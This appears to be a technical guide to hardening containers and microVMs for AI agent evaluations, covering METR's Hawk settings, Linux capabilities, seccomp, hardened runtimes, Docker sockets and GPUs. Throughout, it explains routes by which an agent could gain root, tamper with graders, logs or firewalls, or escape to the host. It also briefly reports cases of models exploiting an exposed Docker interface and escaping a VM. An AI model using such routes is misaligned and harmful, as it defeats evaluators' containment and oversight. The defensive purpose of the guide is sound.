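Hawk's `non_root` option requires the container to run as an ordinary user. It is off by default even at the strict level because, in METR's words, "most tasks are not built for" it. If an evaluator turns it on for an image that runs as root, the container doesn't start and every sample fails. If a task in an evaluation set has its own isolation settings, they replace most of the set's settings, so the task loses `non_root` unless the author repeats it there.

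Package installation is the most common problem. Tools such as `apt` write to system directories that belong to root, so an ordinary user can't install packages with them. According to DevOpsCube, many older images write to root's directories, install packages when they start, or otherwise depend on running as root (user ID 0).

Task authors can fix much of this in the image, as in the date-parsing example, but doing so for a large suite is a lot of work. Mapped root avoids most of these repairs. `apt` and `yum` work in a mapped container because their processes have user number 0 there. Someone who mainly wants to protect the host can keep the existing images and turn on the mapping, provided the tasks don't need features that conflict with it. Docker's mapping doesn't work with the host's network, and mapped Kubernetes pods can't use volumes on NFS, a common network file system.

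The harness can also depend on root. Inspect installs some of its tools, including a text editor and a persistent command line, in the sandbox as root, so that an agent with an ordinary account can't read the files. This installation fails under Hawk's `non_root` option, because switching to root requires a capability that an ordinary user doesn't have. Inspect then installs the tools as the sandbox's own user, so they still work but the agent can read them.

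METR considers this a problem only if the evaluation depends on the agent being unable to inspect its tools. But if the agent's account owns the files, the agent can probably change them too, and the harness would then run tools that the agent had altered.

Another arrangement, which keeps the tools hidden, is to start the container as root and have the harness install its tools, but run the agent's commands as an ordinary user. The task's author can specify that user with the sandbox's `default_user` setting. At Hawk's strict level, an ordinary user that root switches to this way has no capabilities and can't regain them. This is probably the best compromise for images that need root only during setup.

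Running the agent as an ordinary user works only if the agent can't get the harness to run something as root. METR lists two ways it could: a tool call that specifies root as its user, and task code that runs as root and that the agent can influence, such as scoring code. A scoring script that runs as root should execute the agent's program as the agent's user, because otherwise the program has root's powers too.

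### Sudo and the no-new-privileges setting

`sudo` runs a command as another user, normally root. Root owns the program file, and the file's *setuid bit* makes the kernel run the program with its owner's user ID, whoever starts it. `sudo` then checks whether the caller may continue, usually by asking for a password.

Container images made for developers often let the ordinary user run `sudo` without a password. An agent with user ID 1000 can then run any command as root by putting `sudo` before it. This can happen without hostile intent, because installation instructions routinely begin with `sudo` and models repeat them. A permission profile that lists "ordinary user, ID 1000" for such an image is wrong, because the agent has all of root's powers in that container.

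Removing `sudo` from the image helps, but other programs can also carry the setuid bit. The no-new-privileges setting covers all of them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process with this flag can't gain privileges by starting another program, because the setuid bit no longer changes the user ID and capabilities attached to program files have no effect. Its child processes inherit the flag, and nothing can remove it. With the flag set, `sudo` stops with an error and the agent stays user 1000.

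Docker leaves the `no-new-privileges` flag off by default. Evaluators can turn it on for one container with `--security-opt no-new-privileges`, or for all new containers with `"no-new-privileges": true` in `daemon.json`. The Kubernetes setting is `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`, which Hawk applies at its strict level. Datadog warns that a container created before a change to `daemon.json` keeps its old privileges, so evaluators have to recreate it. To check a running sandbox, they can read the `NoNewPrivs` line in `/proc/self/status`, where 1 means the flag is on.

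The flag doesn't remove privileges that a process already has. An agent that starts as root remains root, and a root process with the SETUID capability can still switch to other accounts. A harness can therefore start as root and run the agent's commands as an ordinary user, and the agent's processes can't then use a setuid program to regain root.

The security blogger raesene (2019) notes that dropping all capabilities has a similar effect to setting `no-new-privileges` for a container that runs as an ordinary user, since its processes can't gain any capabilities. But without `no-new-privileges`, a setuid program can still change its user ID to 0, which is enough to open root's files. Most sandboxes that run as an ordinary user should use both settings.

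Some tasks will break because any solution that uses `sudo` or `su` fails, even if the command itself is harmless. The task author can adapt the image or tell the agent in the instructions that it has no administrator rights. If a task does need root, granting root in the profile is more honest than leaving `sudo` in the image.

### Whether an agent may be root inside a virtual machine

Docker advises running processes in ordinary containers as unprivileged users. But in its own agent product, Docker Sandboxes, each agent runs in a microVM and has an ordinary account with `sudo` rights. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the protection comes from the virtual machine's boundary, "not in-VM privilege separation".

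Anthropic appears to take a similar view. Its managed agent sandboxes run with root and full access to their file system, according to LatticeFlow AI's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)*, which describes a security check for them. The check passes every sandbox in Anthropic's cloud, on the grounds that the platform enforces the boundary from outside. A pass is weak evidence that the boundary holds, because the check only looks up whether the environment is in the cloud and doesn't test the boundary. For customer-hosted sandboxes, the check returns an error, since LatticeFlow AI considers a penetration test necessary to verify their isolation.

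Allowing root in a virtual machine is reasonable as far as the host is concerned, because the machine has its own kernel and even full control of that kernel leaves the agent inside the machine. Root also lets the agent install packages and configure services as a human administrator would, and task authors don't have to rebuild their images. In a suite that measures system administration, removing root would change what the tasks measure.

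Running the agent as an ordinary user adds a second obstacle if the virtual machine's boundary has a flaw, because an attacker would probably have to become root inside the virtual machine before attacking anything outside it. This is a reasonable precaution when an evaluation asks a model to break out, or when the host holds valuable credentials. The case for it is weaker for a routine coding task on a machine that holds nothing else.

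The better argument against giving an agent root is that root can read hidden tests, change the harness's tools, delete logs and remove firewall rules inside the virtual machine. The machine's outer boundary doesn't prevent any of this. Whether root is acceptable therefore depends on where the other controls are. In one of Hawk's virtual machine configurations, internet traffic goes through a proxy outside the machine, so root inside can't reach any additional sites, whereas it could if the restriction were a firewall rule inside the machine.

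Shared directories also weaken the argument for root. Docker Sandboxes can give the agent write access to the user's project directory on the host, and the virtual machine then doesn't protect those files. An ordinary account wouldn't help much either, because the agent needs write access to do its work.

Evaluators can reasonably allow root when the sandbox has its own kernel and contains nothing that the agent mustn't read or change. If the grader's files or hidden tools must be in the same virtual machine, the agent should have an ordinary account without `sudo`. In a container that shares the host's kernel, the default should be an ordinary user with no-new-privileges, and tasks that need root should get mapped root. On Hawk this includes GPU tasks, even at the strict level.

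## Limiting Linux capabilities, system calls and access to the kernel

On traditional Unix systems, root's processes bypass every permission check in the kernel. Linux has divided root's privileges into capabilities since version 2.2, and the manual page *capabilities(7)* now lists 41 of them.

### The 14 capabilities Docker grants by default

A container's root user gets 14 of the 41 Linux capabilities by default, according to a copy of Docker's run reference hosted by Chromium. The first column below gives each capability's number in the kernel.

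| Number | Capability | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CHOWN | giving a file to any user or group |
| 1 | DAC_OVERRIDE | reading, writing and running files whatever their permissions |
| 3 | FOWNER | changing the permissions and timestamps of other users' files |
| 4 | FSETID | keeping a file's setuid and setgid bits when its contents change |
| 5 | KILL | sending signals to any user's processes, for example to stop them |
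| 6 | SETGID | switching to any group |
| 7 | SETUID | switching to any user |
| 8 | SETPCAP | changing the limits on a process's own capabilities |
| 10 | NET_BIND_SERVICE | listening on ports below 1024 |
| 13 | NET_RAW | sending and receiving raw network packets |
| 18 | SYS_CHROOT | changing a process's root directory |
| 27 | MKNOD | creating device files |
| 29 | AUDIT_WRITE | writing to the kernel's audit log |
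| 31 | SETFCAP | attaching capabilities to program files |

Most of these capabilities apply only to resources visible inside the container. KILL can't stop a process on the host, because the container has its own list of processes. MKNOD can create a device file, but Docker separately controls which devices a container may open. DAC_OVERRIDE covers every file in the container, including any bind-mounted host files.

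Some of the 27 capabilities that Docker withholds would let a container affect the whole machine. SYS_MODULE allows loading code into the kernel, and SYS_TIME allows setting the clock, which the container shares with the host and every other evaluation on it. DAC_READ_SEARCH gives narrower file access than DAC_OVERRIDE, covering only reading, but it also permits a system call that Docker lists as the cause of an old container breakout.

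Task authors sometimes request capabilities their tasks don't need. For example, a debugging task rarely needs SYS_PTRACE, because on Linux 4.8 and later, Docker's default settings already let a debugger trace the user's own programs. SYS_PTRACE adds the ability to trace other users' programs. According to Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.3.1 L1 Docker Linux.audit*, a set of security checks, kernel settings passed with `--sysctl` can allow ping without NET_RAW and the use of low ports without NET_BIND_SERVICE. Recent versions of Docker open low ports to ordinary users by default, which probably explains how one of Davidovich and colleagues' solutions could use port 22 with no capabilities.

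### Why SYS_ADMIN is so broad

The manual page has 31 entries in its list of what the SYS_ADMIN capability permits. A process with this capability can mount file systems, create namespaces, exceed the limit on the number of processes, and change which devices a group of processes may use. It can also suspend the seccomp filter of a process it is tracing. Several of these operations involve the mechanisms that confine a container. METR describes SYS_ADMIN as the capability that most container escapes need.

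SYS_ADMIN became this broad gradually, because developers adding a privileged feature to the kernel must either create a new capability or use an existing one, and many chose SYS_ADMIN. The manual page says that it can plausibly be called "the new root" and that developers should not make the problem worse. Linux 5.8 and 5.9 added three narrower capabilities, BPF, PERFMON and CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, which cover some of the same powers. SYS_ADMIN still includes those powers so that old programs keep working. If a task has to read performance counters, its profile should therefore grant PERFMON rather than SYS_ADMIN.

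Tasks often need SYS_ADMIN because they mount something. One example in the run reference mounts a remote directory over SSH, which requires both SYS_ADMIN and a device file. If the task only needs the files, the harness can copy them into the container before the agent starts.

Docker's run reference recommends NET_ADMIN over privileged mode for changing network interfaces. NET_ADMIN is narrower than privileged mode, but it also permits changing firewall rules and routes. If a firewall inside the container's own network namespace keeps the agent off the internet, an agent with NET_ADMIN can remove it.

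### Reading a capability mask

The kernel stores a process's capabilities as a row of bits, one for each capability, and shows the row as a hexadecimal number called a mask. Any process can read its own masks in the file `/proc/self/status`. For root in a default Docker container, two of the lines are:

```text
CapEff: 00000000a80425fb
CapBnd: 00000000a80425fb
```

`CapEff` is the effective set, which the kernel uses for permission checks. `CapBnd` is the bounding set, which limits the capabilities the process can gain by starting another program.

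Each hexadecimal digit covers four capabilities, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. The rightmost digit covers numbers 0 to 3, the next covers 4 to 7, and so on. The digit b stands for 11, which is 1 + 2 + 8, so capabilities 0, 1 and 3 are on and 2 is off. The table decodes the whole mask from right to left.

| Digit | Numbers covered | Sum | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0–3 | 1 + 2 + 8 | CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER |
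| f | 4–7 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 | FSETID, KILL, SETGID, SETUID |
| 5 | 8–11 | 1 + 4 | SETPCAP, NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| 2 | 12–15 | 2 | NET_RAW |
| 4 | 16–19 | 4 | SYS_CHROOT |
| 0 | 20–23 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 24–27 | 8 | MKNOD |
| a | 28–31 | 2 + 8 | AUDIT_WRITE, SETFCAP |

The command `capsh --decode=a80425fb` also decodes the mask, and *Docker Runtime Capabilities* (2019) shows it printing these 14 names. Few container images include `capsh`, but a reviewer can copy the mask from the container and decode it on any Linux machine that has the tool.

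A reviewer with little time should check the sixth digit from the right in the container's hexadecimal capability mask. SYS_ADMIN is capability number 21, so adding it to Docker's default set changes that digit from 0 to 2 and makes the mask a82425fb. In privileged mode, which grants all 41 capabilities, the mask is 1ffffffffff.

For an ordinary user, `CapEff` is normally all zeros, but `CapBnd` is still `a80425fb` unless someone dropped the capabilities at launch. An agent running as that user currently has none of root's capabilities, but it could gain all 14 by running a setuid program unless no-new-privileges is on.

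### The six capabilities that Hawk returns to root

At Hawk's strict level, root keeps six capabilities: CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, KILL, SETGID and SETUID. Each capability's number is its bit position in the hexadecimal mask. CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE and FOWNER make the last digit 1 + 2 + 8 = 11, or b. KILL, SETGID and SETUID make the digit to its left 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, or e. Root's mask is therefore eb, with leading zeros.

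Docker's default mask ends in fb, which covers the first seven capabilities in the table. Hawk restores all of these except FSETID, and none of the other seven. On a Nitro microVM, however, it adds NET_BIND_SERVICE, making the mask 4eb, unless the task drops that capability.

METR doesn't say why tasks need each of the six capabilities, but the way common Linux tools work suggests some reasons. Installing a package with `apt` can use five of them. The installer assigns files to service accounts (CHOWN), sets permissions on files it no longer owns (FOWNER) and writes to directories that belong to those accounts (DAC_OVERRIDE). `apt` also downloads packages under a less privileged account, which it switches to with SETUID and SETGID. PostgreSQL won't run as root, so a root process that starts it has to switch accounts in the same way. KILL lets root stop a program running under another account,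 such as a stuck nginx worker.

Removing DAC_OVERRIDE can also interfere with scoring. Without it, root has to obey file permissions and can't open a private file that belongs to user 1000, so a scoring script that runs as root might be unable to read the agent's work.

Some tasks will still fail with only these six. Packet capture needs NET_RAW, and SSH servers commonly use SYS_CHROOT to confine part of their own code. A task can't add either at the strict level, because Hawk removes any additions. It can drop some of the six, and Hawk won't restore them.

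These six capabilities give an agent the usual power of root over files and accounts inside the container, so user accounts there don't protect anything from it. Most of the remaining risk to the host comes from writable bind mounts and kernel flaws.

The capability mask doesn't show which kernel the capabilities apply to. On a hardened runtime, root's six capabilities apply to a substitute kernel or to a microVM's own kernel. A GPU task at Hawk's strict level runs in an ordinary container, so the same six capabilities (mask `eb`) apply to the host's kernel.

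### What a seccomp profile adds

A seccomp profile can reject a system call before the kernel runs any of the code for that call, including the capability check. Docker's default profile lists the permitted calls, and any other call returns an error. According to Docker, the profile disables about 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective".

Many of those 44 calls would fail in a default container anyway because it lacks the capabilities they require. Mounting a file system, for example, requires SYS_ADMIN as well as the profile's permission. The profile adds more protection against calls that require no capability. It blocks access to the kernel's keyring, a store for cryptographic keys, because containers don't get a keyring of their own. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because of flaws that could let a program break out of a container.

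Docker's default seccomp profile adjusts to the container's capabilities. If somebody adds SYS_ADMIN, Docker also permits the system calls that go with it, so a single line in a configuration file loosens both the capability limits and the system call filter.

Docker recommends keeping the default profile. A stricter profile can work for a program that repeats the same operations, like the databases and web servers that Wan and colleagues traced. If the sandbox runs an agent with a command line, a stricter profile would probably block legitimate solutions and still let the agent reach a lot of kernel code.

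If a task needs a blocked system call, its author can copy the default seccomp profile and add that call. Setting `seccomp=unconfined` would also allow the call, but it removes the whole filter. Hawk rejects both `unconfined` and custom profiles, even at its standard level.

### Setting the limits and checking them

1. Drop all capabilities in the configuration that launches the container.
2. Add back, by name, the ones that the task's audit showed to be necessary.
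3. Keep the default seccomp profile.
4. Start the sandbox and check its masks from inside.

NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, a guide to its agent sandbox NemoClaw, explains that a Dockerfile can't enforce dropped capabilities (step 1) because the software that launches the container controls them. If somebody reuses a carefully built image with `docker run` and no capability options, the container therefore gets the 14 default capabilities again.

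The fragment below uses the earlier example of a web service on port 80, in a sandbox where low ports require NET_BIND_SERVICE. Docker Compose, which starts a set of containers from one file, reads it as follows:

```yaml
services:
  web:
    image: web-task:1.0
    user: "0"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    cap_add: [NET_BIND_SERVICE, SETGID, SETUID]
    security_opt:
      - no-new-privileges:true
```

The equivalent part of a Kubernetes pod is:

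```yaml
containers:
  - name: web
    image: web-task:1.0
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 0
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
        add: ["NET_BIND_SERVICE", "SETGID", "SETUID"]
      seccompProfile:
        type: RuntimeDefault
```

Only the Kubernetes version includes a seccomp setting. Docker applies its default profile automatically, while Kubernetes applies none unless the pod's configuration specifies one or an administrator has changed the default for the machine. Someone who translates a Compose file into a Kubernetes one line by line can lose the filter without seeing an error.

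A platform may also restrict which capabilities a task can add. At Hawk's standard level, a task may add only NET_BIND_SERVICE, so Hawk would reject this fragment.

For step 4, the evaluator runs this command in the container:

```text
grep -E '^(CapEff|CapBnd|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp):' /proc/self/status
```

With the Compose fragment, the output should be:

```text
CapEff: 00000000000004c0
CapBnd: 00000000000004c0
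NoNewPrivs: 1
Seccomp: 2
```

In the mask, the hexadecimal digit 4 stands for NET_BIND_SERVICE, and c (4 + 8 = 12) stands for SETGID and SETUID together. A `Seccomp` value of 2 means a filter is active, but doesn't show which one.

The command should go through the harness and run as the agent's user, because a process started another way can have different limits. In NemoClaw, the start-up script limits how many processes the agent can create, but NVIDIA warns that shells opened through a separate connect command don't inherit the limit. When the script switches from root to another user, it also tries to remove leftover capabilities from the bounding set. If the tool for this is missing, the script prints a warning and continues, so reading the script alone isn't enough to confirm that the capabilities were removed.

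Trying an operation that should fail is also useful. Mounting a temporary file system is harmless, and Docker uses it as an example of something a default container can't do.

### Why the host's kernel remains exposed

An agent with an empty capability mask and a seccomp filter can still make roughly 300 system calls, and the host's kernel carries out each of them. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) notes that the filter reduces the attack surface without changing the isolation boundary. The filter doesn't protect against a flaw in the kernel code that handles a permitted call. Containers also share the kernel's internal data, such as its networking state and its cache of recently read files.

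In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography interface that affected kernels going back to about 2017. Docker (2026) reported that a program in a default container could exploit it without any special capabilities, and could alter file contents as the host and other containers saw them. Dropping all 14 default capabilities would therefore not have prevented such an attack.

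The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix, so Docker tried to block access to the flawed code with seccomp. Seccomp can't inspect arguments that a program passes indirectly, through memory. Docker therefore had to block one older system call completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The next release, 29.4.3, restored that call and instead relied mainly on AppArmor and SELinux, kernel features that check an operation when the kernel carries it out. Docker still considers a kernel update the real fix.

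A task with its own copy of the seccomp profile doesn't receive Docker's changes to the default, so somebody has to update the copy by hand. Rootless containers lack AppArmor, so they would have missed part of the protection on machines that rely on it.

The software that starts containers can also have flaws. shayon.dev lists four from 2024 and 2025 in runc, the standard program for starting containers. One let containers access the host's file system, and the other three let them write to protected host files. Maintaining a sandbox therefore includes keeping the kernel and Docker up to date, even when no task has changed.

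The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models took unsanctioned actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the advice ranks compute isolation on a scale, from an agent running beside other work with no isolation to an agent on dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents might find and exploit weak configurations or flaws in technical controls. A container on a shared machine falls somewhere in the middle of that scale, and its boundary depends on correct configuration and a sound kernel. NVIDIA recommends virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

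### gVisor, Kata and Nitro

Hawk offers three hardened runtimes. They differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls, and each stops some programs from working.

| Runtime | Where system calls go | What stops working on Hawk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | the host's kernel | least | none |
| gVisor | a substitute kernel, running as a program on the host | GPUs; tools that read the real kernel's symbols or debugging files | slower system calls |
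| Nitro microVM | the microVM's own kernel | GPUs; programs that build their own sandbox; attaching a debugger to a running program; 32-bit programs, unless enabled | fixed processor, memory and disk allowances |
| Kata microVM | the microVM's own kernel | GPUs; ARM images; 32-bit programs; creating device files | slower program starts on two of its three networks; a cap on data traffic |

gVisor's substitute kernel handles about 200 Linux system calls itself, according to shayon.dev, and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host. An attacker would first need a flaw in gVisor and then a way to reach the host through those 70. Because gVisor intercepts every call, programs that read and write a lot of data slow down most. Short scripts and tests usually run fine.

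Evaluators can misread a gVisor sandbox when they check it from inside. METR explains that the `Seccomp` line shows 0 there and that some interfaces that an ordinary container locks down appear open. gVisor imitates these interfaces, and using them doesn't affect the host. The filter that protects the host applies to gVisor itself, and the agent can't see it. METR therefore advises people who score breakout tests to judge whether the agent reached the host.

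A *Nitro* sandbox is a microVM on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. It has no user namespaces, so Chromium fails unless somebody turns off its own sandbox. METR suggests running such tasks on gVisor. A service on Nitro can't exceed its processor and memory allowances even briefly. If the task requests neither, the service gets half a processor and 2 GiB of memory. Its disk is 10 GiB by default. Anyone moving a task there from an ordinary container should set these figures explicitly, or the agent may fail for lack of memory.

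*Kata* sandboxes are microVMs too, and Hawk's version offers three networks. Two, lockdown and peer, send internet traffic through a proxy outside the machine and record every program that starts. The third, open, doesn't make programs wait to be recorded. In METR's test on half a processor, a loop that ran programs one after another started about 35 a second on lockdown and about 410 on open.

Both figures come from the same kind of virtual machine, so the difference comes from waiting for the record, not from virtualization. Each start took about 29 milliseconds on lockdown and about 2.4 on open. A build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would spend nearly five minutes starting them on lockdown and about 24 seconds on open. The gap was smaller for parallel work. Eight loops at once managed about 190 starts a second on lockdown and 360 on open, and with 64 loops METR found no difference.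 A task with a tight time limit and a serial build could still fail on lockdown for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

Kata also ends a sandbox once more than about 8 GiB of data has moved in and out of it over its lifetime. Command output and copied files count toward this limit, so METR advises putting large datasets and model weights in the image.

Virtual machines can start quickly. Firecracker, another microVM system, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory per machine, according to project figures cited in Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. For most evaluations, the work of adapting tasks is probably a bigger burden than the virtual machine's overhead.

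The runtime also changes how an auditor should interpret a denial. On Nitro, a program that tries to use io_uring gets "operation not permitted", which looks like a missing capability, but no capability will fix it. On Kata, creating a device file fails with the same message even for root. Before granting more privileges, the auditor should run the failed command with the same capabilities in an ordinary container that holds no secrets. If the command works there, the runtime is the cause.

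Most tasks run unchanged at Hawk's strict level, so a hardened runtime is a reasonable default, with ordinary containers reserved for GPU tasks and others that can't run on one. gVisor suits browser tasks and other programs that create their own namespaces. A microVM is the better choice when an evaluation asks a model to attack systems, because it gives the agent a full Linux kernel separate from the host's. However, in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reported for the security company Trail of Bits in August that an agent had also escaped from a virtual machine. These attack evaluations should therefore run on a machine that holds no other work and no valuable credentials.

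## Withholding Docker sockets, privileged mode and devices

An agent that runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities can still take control of the host if it can send commands to the Docker service. Checking the agent's capability mask and seccomp filter won't reveal this, because both restrict only the agent's own processes, and the Docker service runs outside the container.

### Why the Docker socket amounts to root

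The `docker` command sends requests, such as creating a container, to the Docker service through the Docker socket, normally the file `/var/run/docker.sock`. The service carries them out with its own permissions, which are root's permissions on the host unless the service runs in rootless mode.

The Docker service can share any host directory with a container, including the root directory, without limiting what the container may do there. Anyone who can send requests to the service can therefore read and change every file on the host, which is why Docker advises that only trusted users should control it. In rootless mode, access to the socket instead gives a user the rights of the host account that runs Docker, and those rights still include control of every other sandbox under that account.

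The socket belongs to root and the `docker` group. According to Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, any member of that group can gain elevated privileges on the host. Evaluators often add the harness's account to the group so it can start sandboxes, and they should then protect that account as carefully as root's.

Mounting the socket read-only doesn't limit the requests a container can send. The read-only setting prevents changes to the socket file, such as deleting it or changing its permissions. A program can still connect to the socket, because its requests go to the Docker service and leave the file unchanged. Y-Security's *Docker Security Cheat Sheet* calls a read-only mount "not a solution" but says it makes the socket harder to exploit. The second claim seems overstated, since every request still gets through.

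Some teams put a filtering proxy between the container and the socket. This is safer than direct access, but Docker's requests are hard to sort into safe and unsafe ones. Some read-only requests can return another container's files or its environment variables, which often include passwords. If the agent is allowed to create containers, the proxy has to check every option the agent chooses. It is safer to give an agent under evaluation no route to the host's Docker service.

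On developers' machines, Docker Desktop can restrict socket mounts to a list of approved images. According to Docker, the check compares each image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, so giving another image an approved name doesn't bypass the restriction. The list can include images for a harness's helper containers, but shouldn't include the agent's image.

The Docker service can also accept requests through a network port, in which case a container needs no mount to reach it. Docker warns that containers may be able to reach this port even when a firewall blocks other machines. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes an early case in which a model used a Docker interface that a configuration mistake had left exposed. If the harness runs on a different machine from the sandboxes, it can send its requests over SSH, which avoids opening a Docker port.

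### What privileged mode changes

Docker's `--privileged` option exists for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker, but people also use it to avoid permission errors. The table compares a default container at launch with the same container given the SYS_ADMIN capability and with a privileged one.

| Protection | Default | SYS_ADMIN added | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities available to root | 14 | 15 | all 41 |
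| Seccomp | default profile | default profile, with more calls allowed | off |
| AppArmor profile and SELinux label, where the host uses them | on | on | off |
| Host devices | a few basic ones | a few basic ones | all |
| `/sys`, which contains kernel and hardware settings | read-only | read-only | writable |
| Control group settings | read-only | read-only | writable |
| Sensitive files in `/proc` | hidden | hidden | visible |

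The last row comes from Red Hat, and Docker lists the other changes. Docker warns that a privileged container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host.

Using privileged mode to give a task one missing capability also grants 26 others and removes protections unrelated to capabilities. shayon.dev describes developers who build a second sandbox inside a container to hide processes from one another. They need to mount a new `/proc`, which normally requires SYS_ADMIN, so they turn on privileged mode. This adds one layer of separation but removes seccomp, the capability limits and the device restrictions, arguably leaving the setup weaker than an ordinary container with no second sandbox.

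Adding only SYS_ADMIN would keep more of the protections in the table, but gVisor is a better choice here because it can run a second sandbox without extra privileges on the host.

Privileged mode can also override restrictions elsewhere in the configuration. Docker lets an evaluator make a device read-only by adding `:r` to its name, but ignores the suffix in a privileged container. A reviewer who reads only the device line would think the agent couldn't write to the device.

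Privileged mode doesn't change the container's user, and the container keeps its own process list and network. An agent running as user 1000 in a privileged container therefore doesn't start with root's powers, but it can gain all 41 capabilities through a setuid program such as `sudo` unless no-new-privileges is on.

Privileged mode is less dangerous under a rootless container engine because, according to Red Hat, the container gets no more access than the user who launched it.

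### Shared host namespaces and raw disks

A container normally has its own process list, network and shared memory. Docker has an option to share each of these with the host, and separate options for devices.

| Option | What it exposes | Narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| `--pid=host` | every process on the host, often with the command that started it | share the process list of one other container |
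| `--network=host` | the host's network connections, including services meant only for programs on the host | a private network between the containers that need it |
| `--ipc=host` | shared memory belonging to programs on the host | `--shm-size`, which enlarges the container's own shared memory |
| `--uts=host` | the host's name | a made-up name for the container |
| `--device` with a disk | every unencrypted file on that disk, whoever owns it | a copy of the necessary data as an ordinary file |
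| `--device-cgroup-rule` with a `*` | every device of one type, including any added later | each device by name |

Sharing the host's namespaces can make otherwise harmless capabilities dangerous. With `--pid=host`, root's KILL capability extends to the host's processes, so the agent could stop the harness or another evaluation. With `--network=host`, an agent that has NET_ADMIN could change the host's firewall.

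Evaluators sometimes use `--network=host` so that a program on the host can connect to a service in the container. Docker can publish only that service's port instead. The option `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:80` makes port 80 in the container available on port 8080 of the host, but only to programs on the host. Without the address, Docker publishes the port on every network interface, and other machines can reach it even if the administrator has blocked it with UFW, a Linux firewall tool.

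A disk device gives direct access to the stored data, bypassing the file system, so file owners, permissions and read-only mounts don't protect anything on it. By default, a container can read and write any device that an evaluator adds with `--device`. Read-only access would prevent damage to the disk, but the agent could still read any credentials or test answers stored there.

Many disk forensics tools can read a disk image, an ordinary file that contains a copy of a disk's contents, instead of a disk device. For tasks that use these tools, the task's author can put the image in the container and grant no device.

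### Narrower choices for common needs

Building container images is probably the most common reason to mount the Docker socket. BoostSecurity's *k8s-docker-daemon* recommends buildah or kaniko, two programs that build images without the Docker service. This advice is several years old, so evaluators should check that the tool they choose is still maintained.

Some tasks, such as repairing a Docker Compose file, require Docker itself. For these, the sandbox can be a virtual machine with its own Docker service. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, the agent's `docker` commands go to a service inside its microVM, and Docker says the agent has no path to the host's service. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, provisional guidance from the University of Cambridge, describes a trial of the product for coding agents and notes that the machines running these agents often hold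 cloud credentials and can affect production systems.

An agent that controls the inner Docker service is root in the virtual machine, so the grader's files should be kept outside that machine. Docker's isolation also doesn't cover tool servers that a user registers through its MCP gateway, which connects agents to outside tools. Those servers run on the host, and any that start containers do so through the host's Docker service.

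Running a second Docker service inside an ordinary container is not a safe substitute for a virtual machine, because the outer container has to be privileged. Docker's "rootless" Docker-in-Docker image runs the inner service as user 1000, but Docker says the outer container still needs `--privileged` to turn off seccomp, AppArmor and the masks over sensitive files.

Other tasks mount the socket because the agent needs a database or web server in a second container. The harness can start both containers before the agent begins. If restarting the database is part of the task, the harness can offer a tool that restarts only that container. The tool shouldn't accept a container name or Docker options from the agent, because the agent could then affect other containers on the host.

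A task may also require the agent to run virtual machines. Running them at normal speed requires `/dev/kvm`, the device through which programs use the host kernel's virtualization features. Granting only that device gives the agent much less access than privileged mode, but it still directly exposes a complex part of the host's kernel. Such a task should run on a dedicated host that holds no other work or credentials, and evaluators should wipe the host after each run. If the virtual machines are small, the agent can instead use software emulation, which is slow but needs no device.

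The same goes for tasks that ask an agent to break out of a virtual machine, which Dinaburg found an agent could do quickly. Virtual machines are hard to seal completely because people need to exchange files with them, see their screens and usually give them some network access.

Debugging rarely needs privileged mode, because SYS_PTRACE is enough even for tracing another user's programs. Docker's documentation has an example of tracing a web server from a second container that shares the server's process list and has SYS_PTRACE. The example also turns off seccomp, but doing so is probably unnecessary on current systems. Running the debugger in the same container as the program is simpler.

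Evaluations that measure whether a model can escape a container may have to include one of these dangerous settings on purpose. The weakened container should then run inside a second, stronger sandbox, so that a successful escape leads to the outer sandbox instead of the evaluators' machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents a benchmark of escape tasks that uses this arrangement and puts the string the model has to find in the outer sandbox.

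### GPUs

A GPU is harder to withhold than the other devices because a training task can't use a copied file in its place. The training program has to communicate with NVIDIA's driver, which normally runs in the host's kernel.

Hawk's hardened runtimes don't support GPUs. At the strict level, a GPU container therefore starts only if the evaluator sets `allow_gpu`, and it runs on the host's kernel. The strict level's other limits still apply to it, and containers in the same sandbox without a GPU keep their hardened runtime. For GPU tasks that also run untrusted code, METR suggests disabling internet access, monitoring more closely, and either requiring human approval of the agent's actions or using dedicated machines.

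Task authors can reduce the risk by configuring containers separately. Suppose an agent has to test downloaded programs and then train a model on the results. The programs can run in a container with no GPU, on a hardened runtime, while only the training runs on the host's kernel. This works only if the agent's commands run in the container without the GPU and it can start the training through a narrow tool, because an agent with a command line in the GPU container can run anything there.

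Outside Hawk, gVisor and some microVMs do support GPUs, with restrictions.

| Runtime | Where the NVIDIA driver runs | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | host's kernel | none |
| gVisor | host's kernel, with gVisor filtering requests to it | certain GPUs and driver versions |
| Kata microVM with NVIDIA's software | microVM's kernel | one microVM gets all of the machine's GPUs |
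| Docker Sandboxes microVM | microVM's kernel | experimental; x86-64 Linux hosts; the GPU must have no other use |

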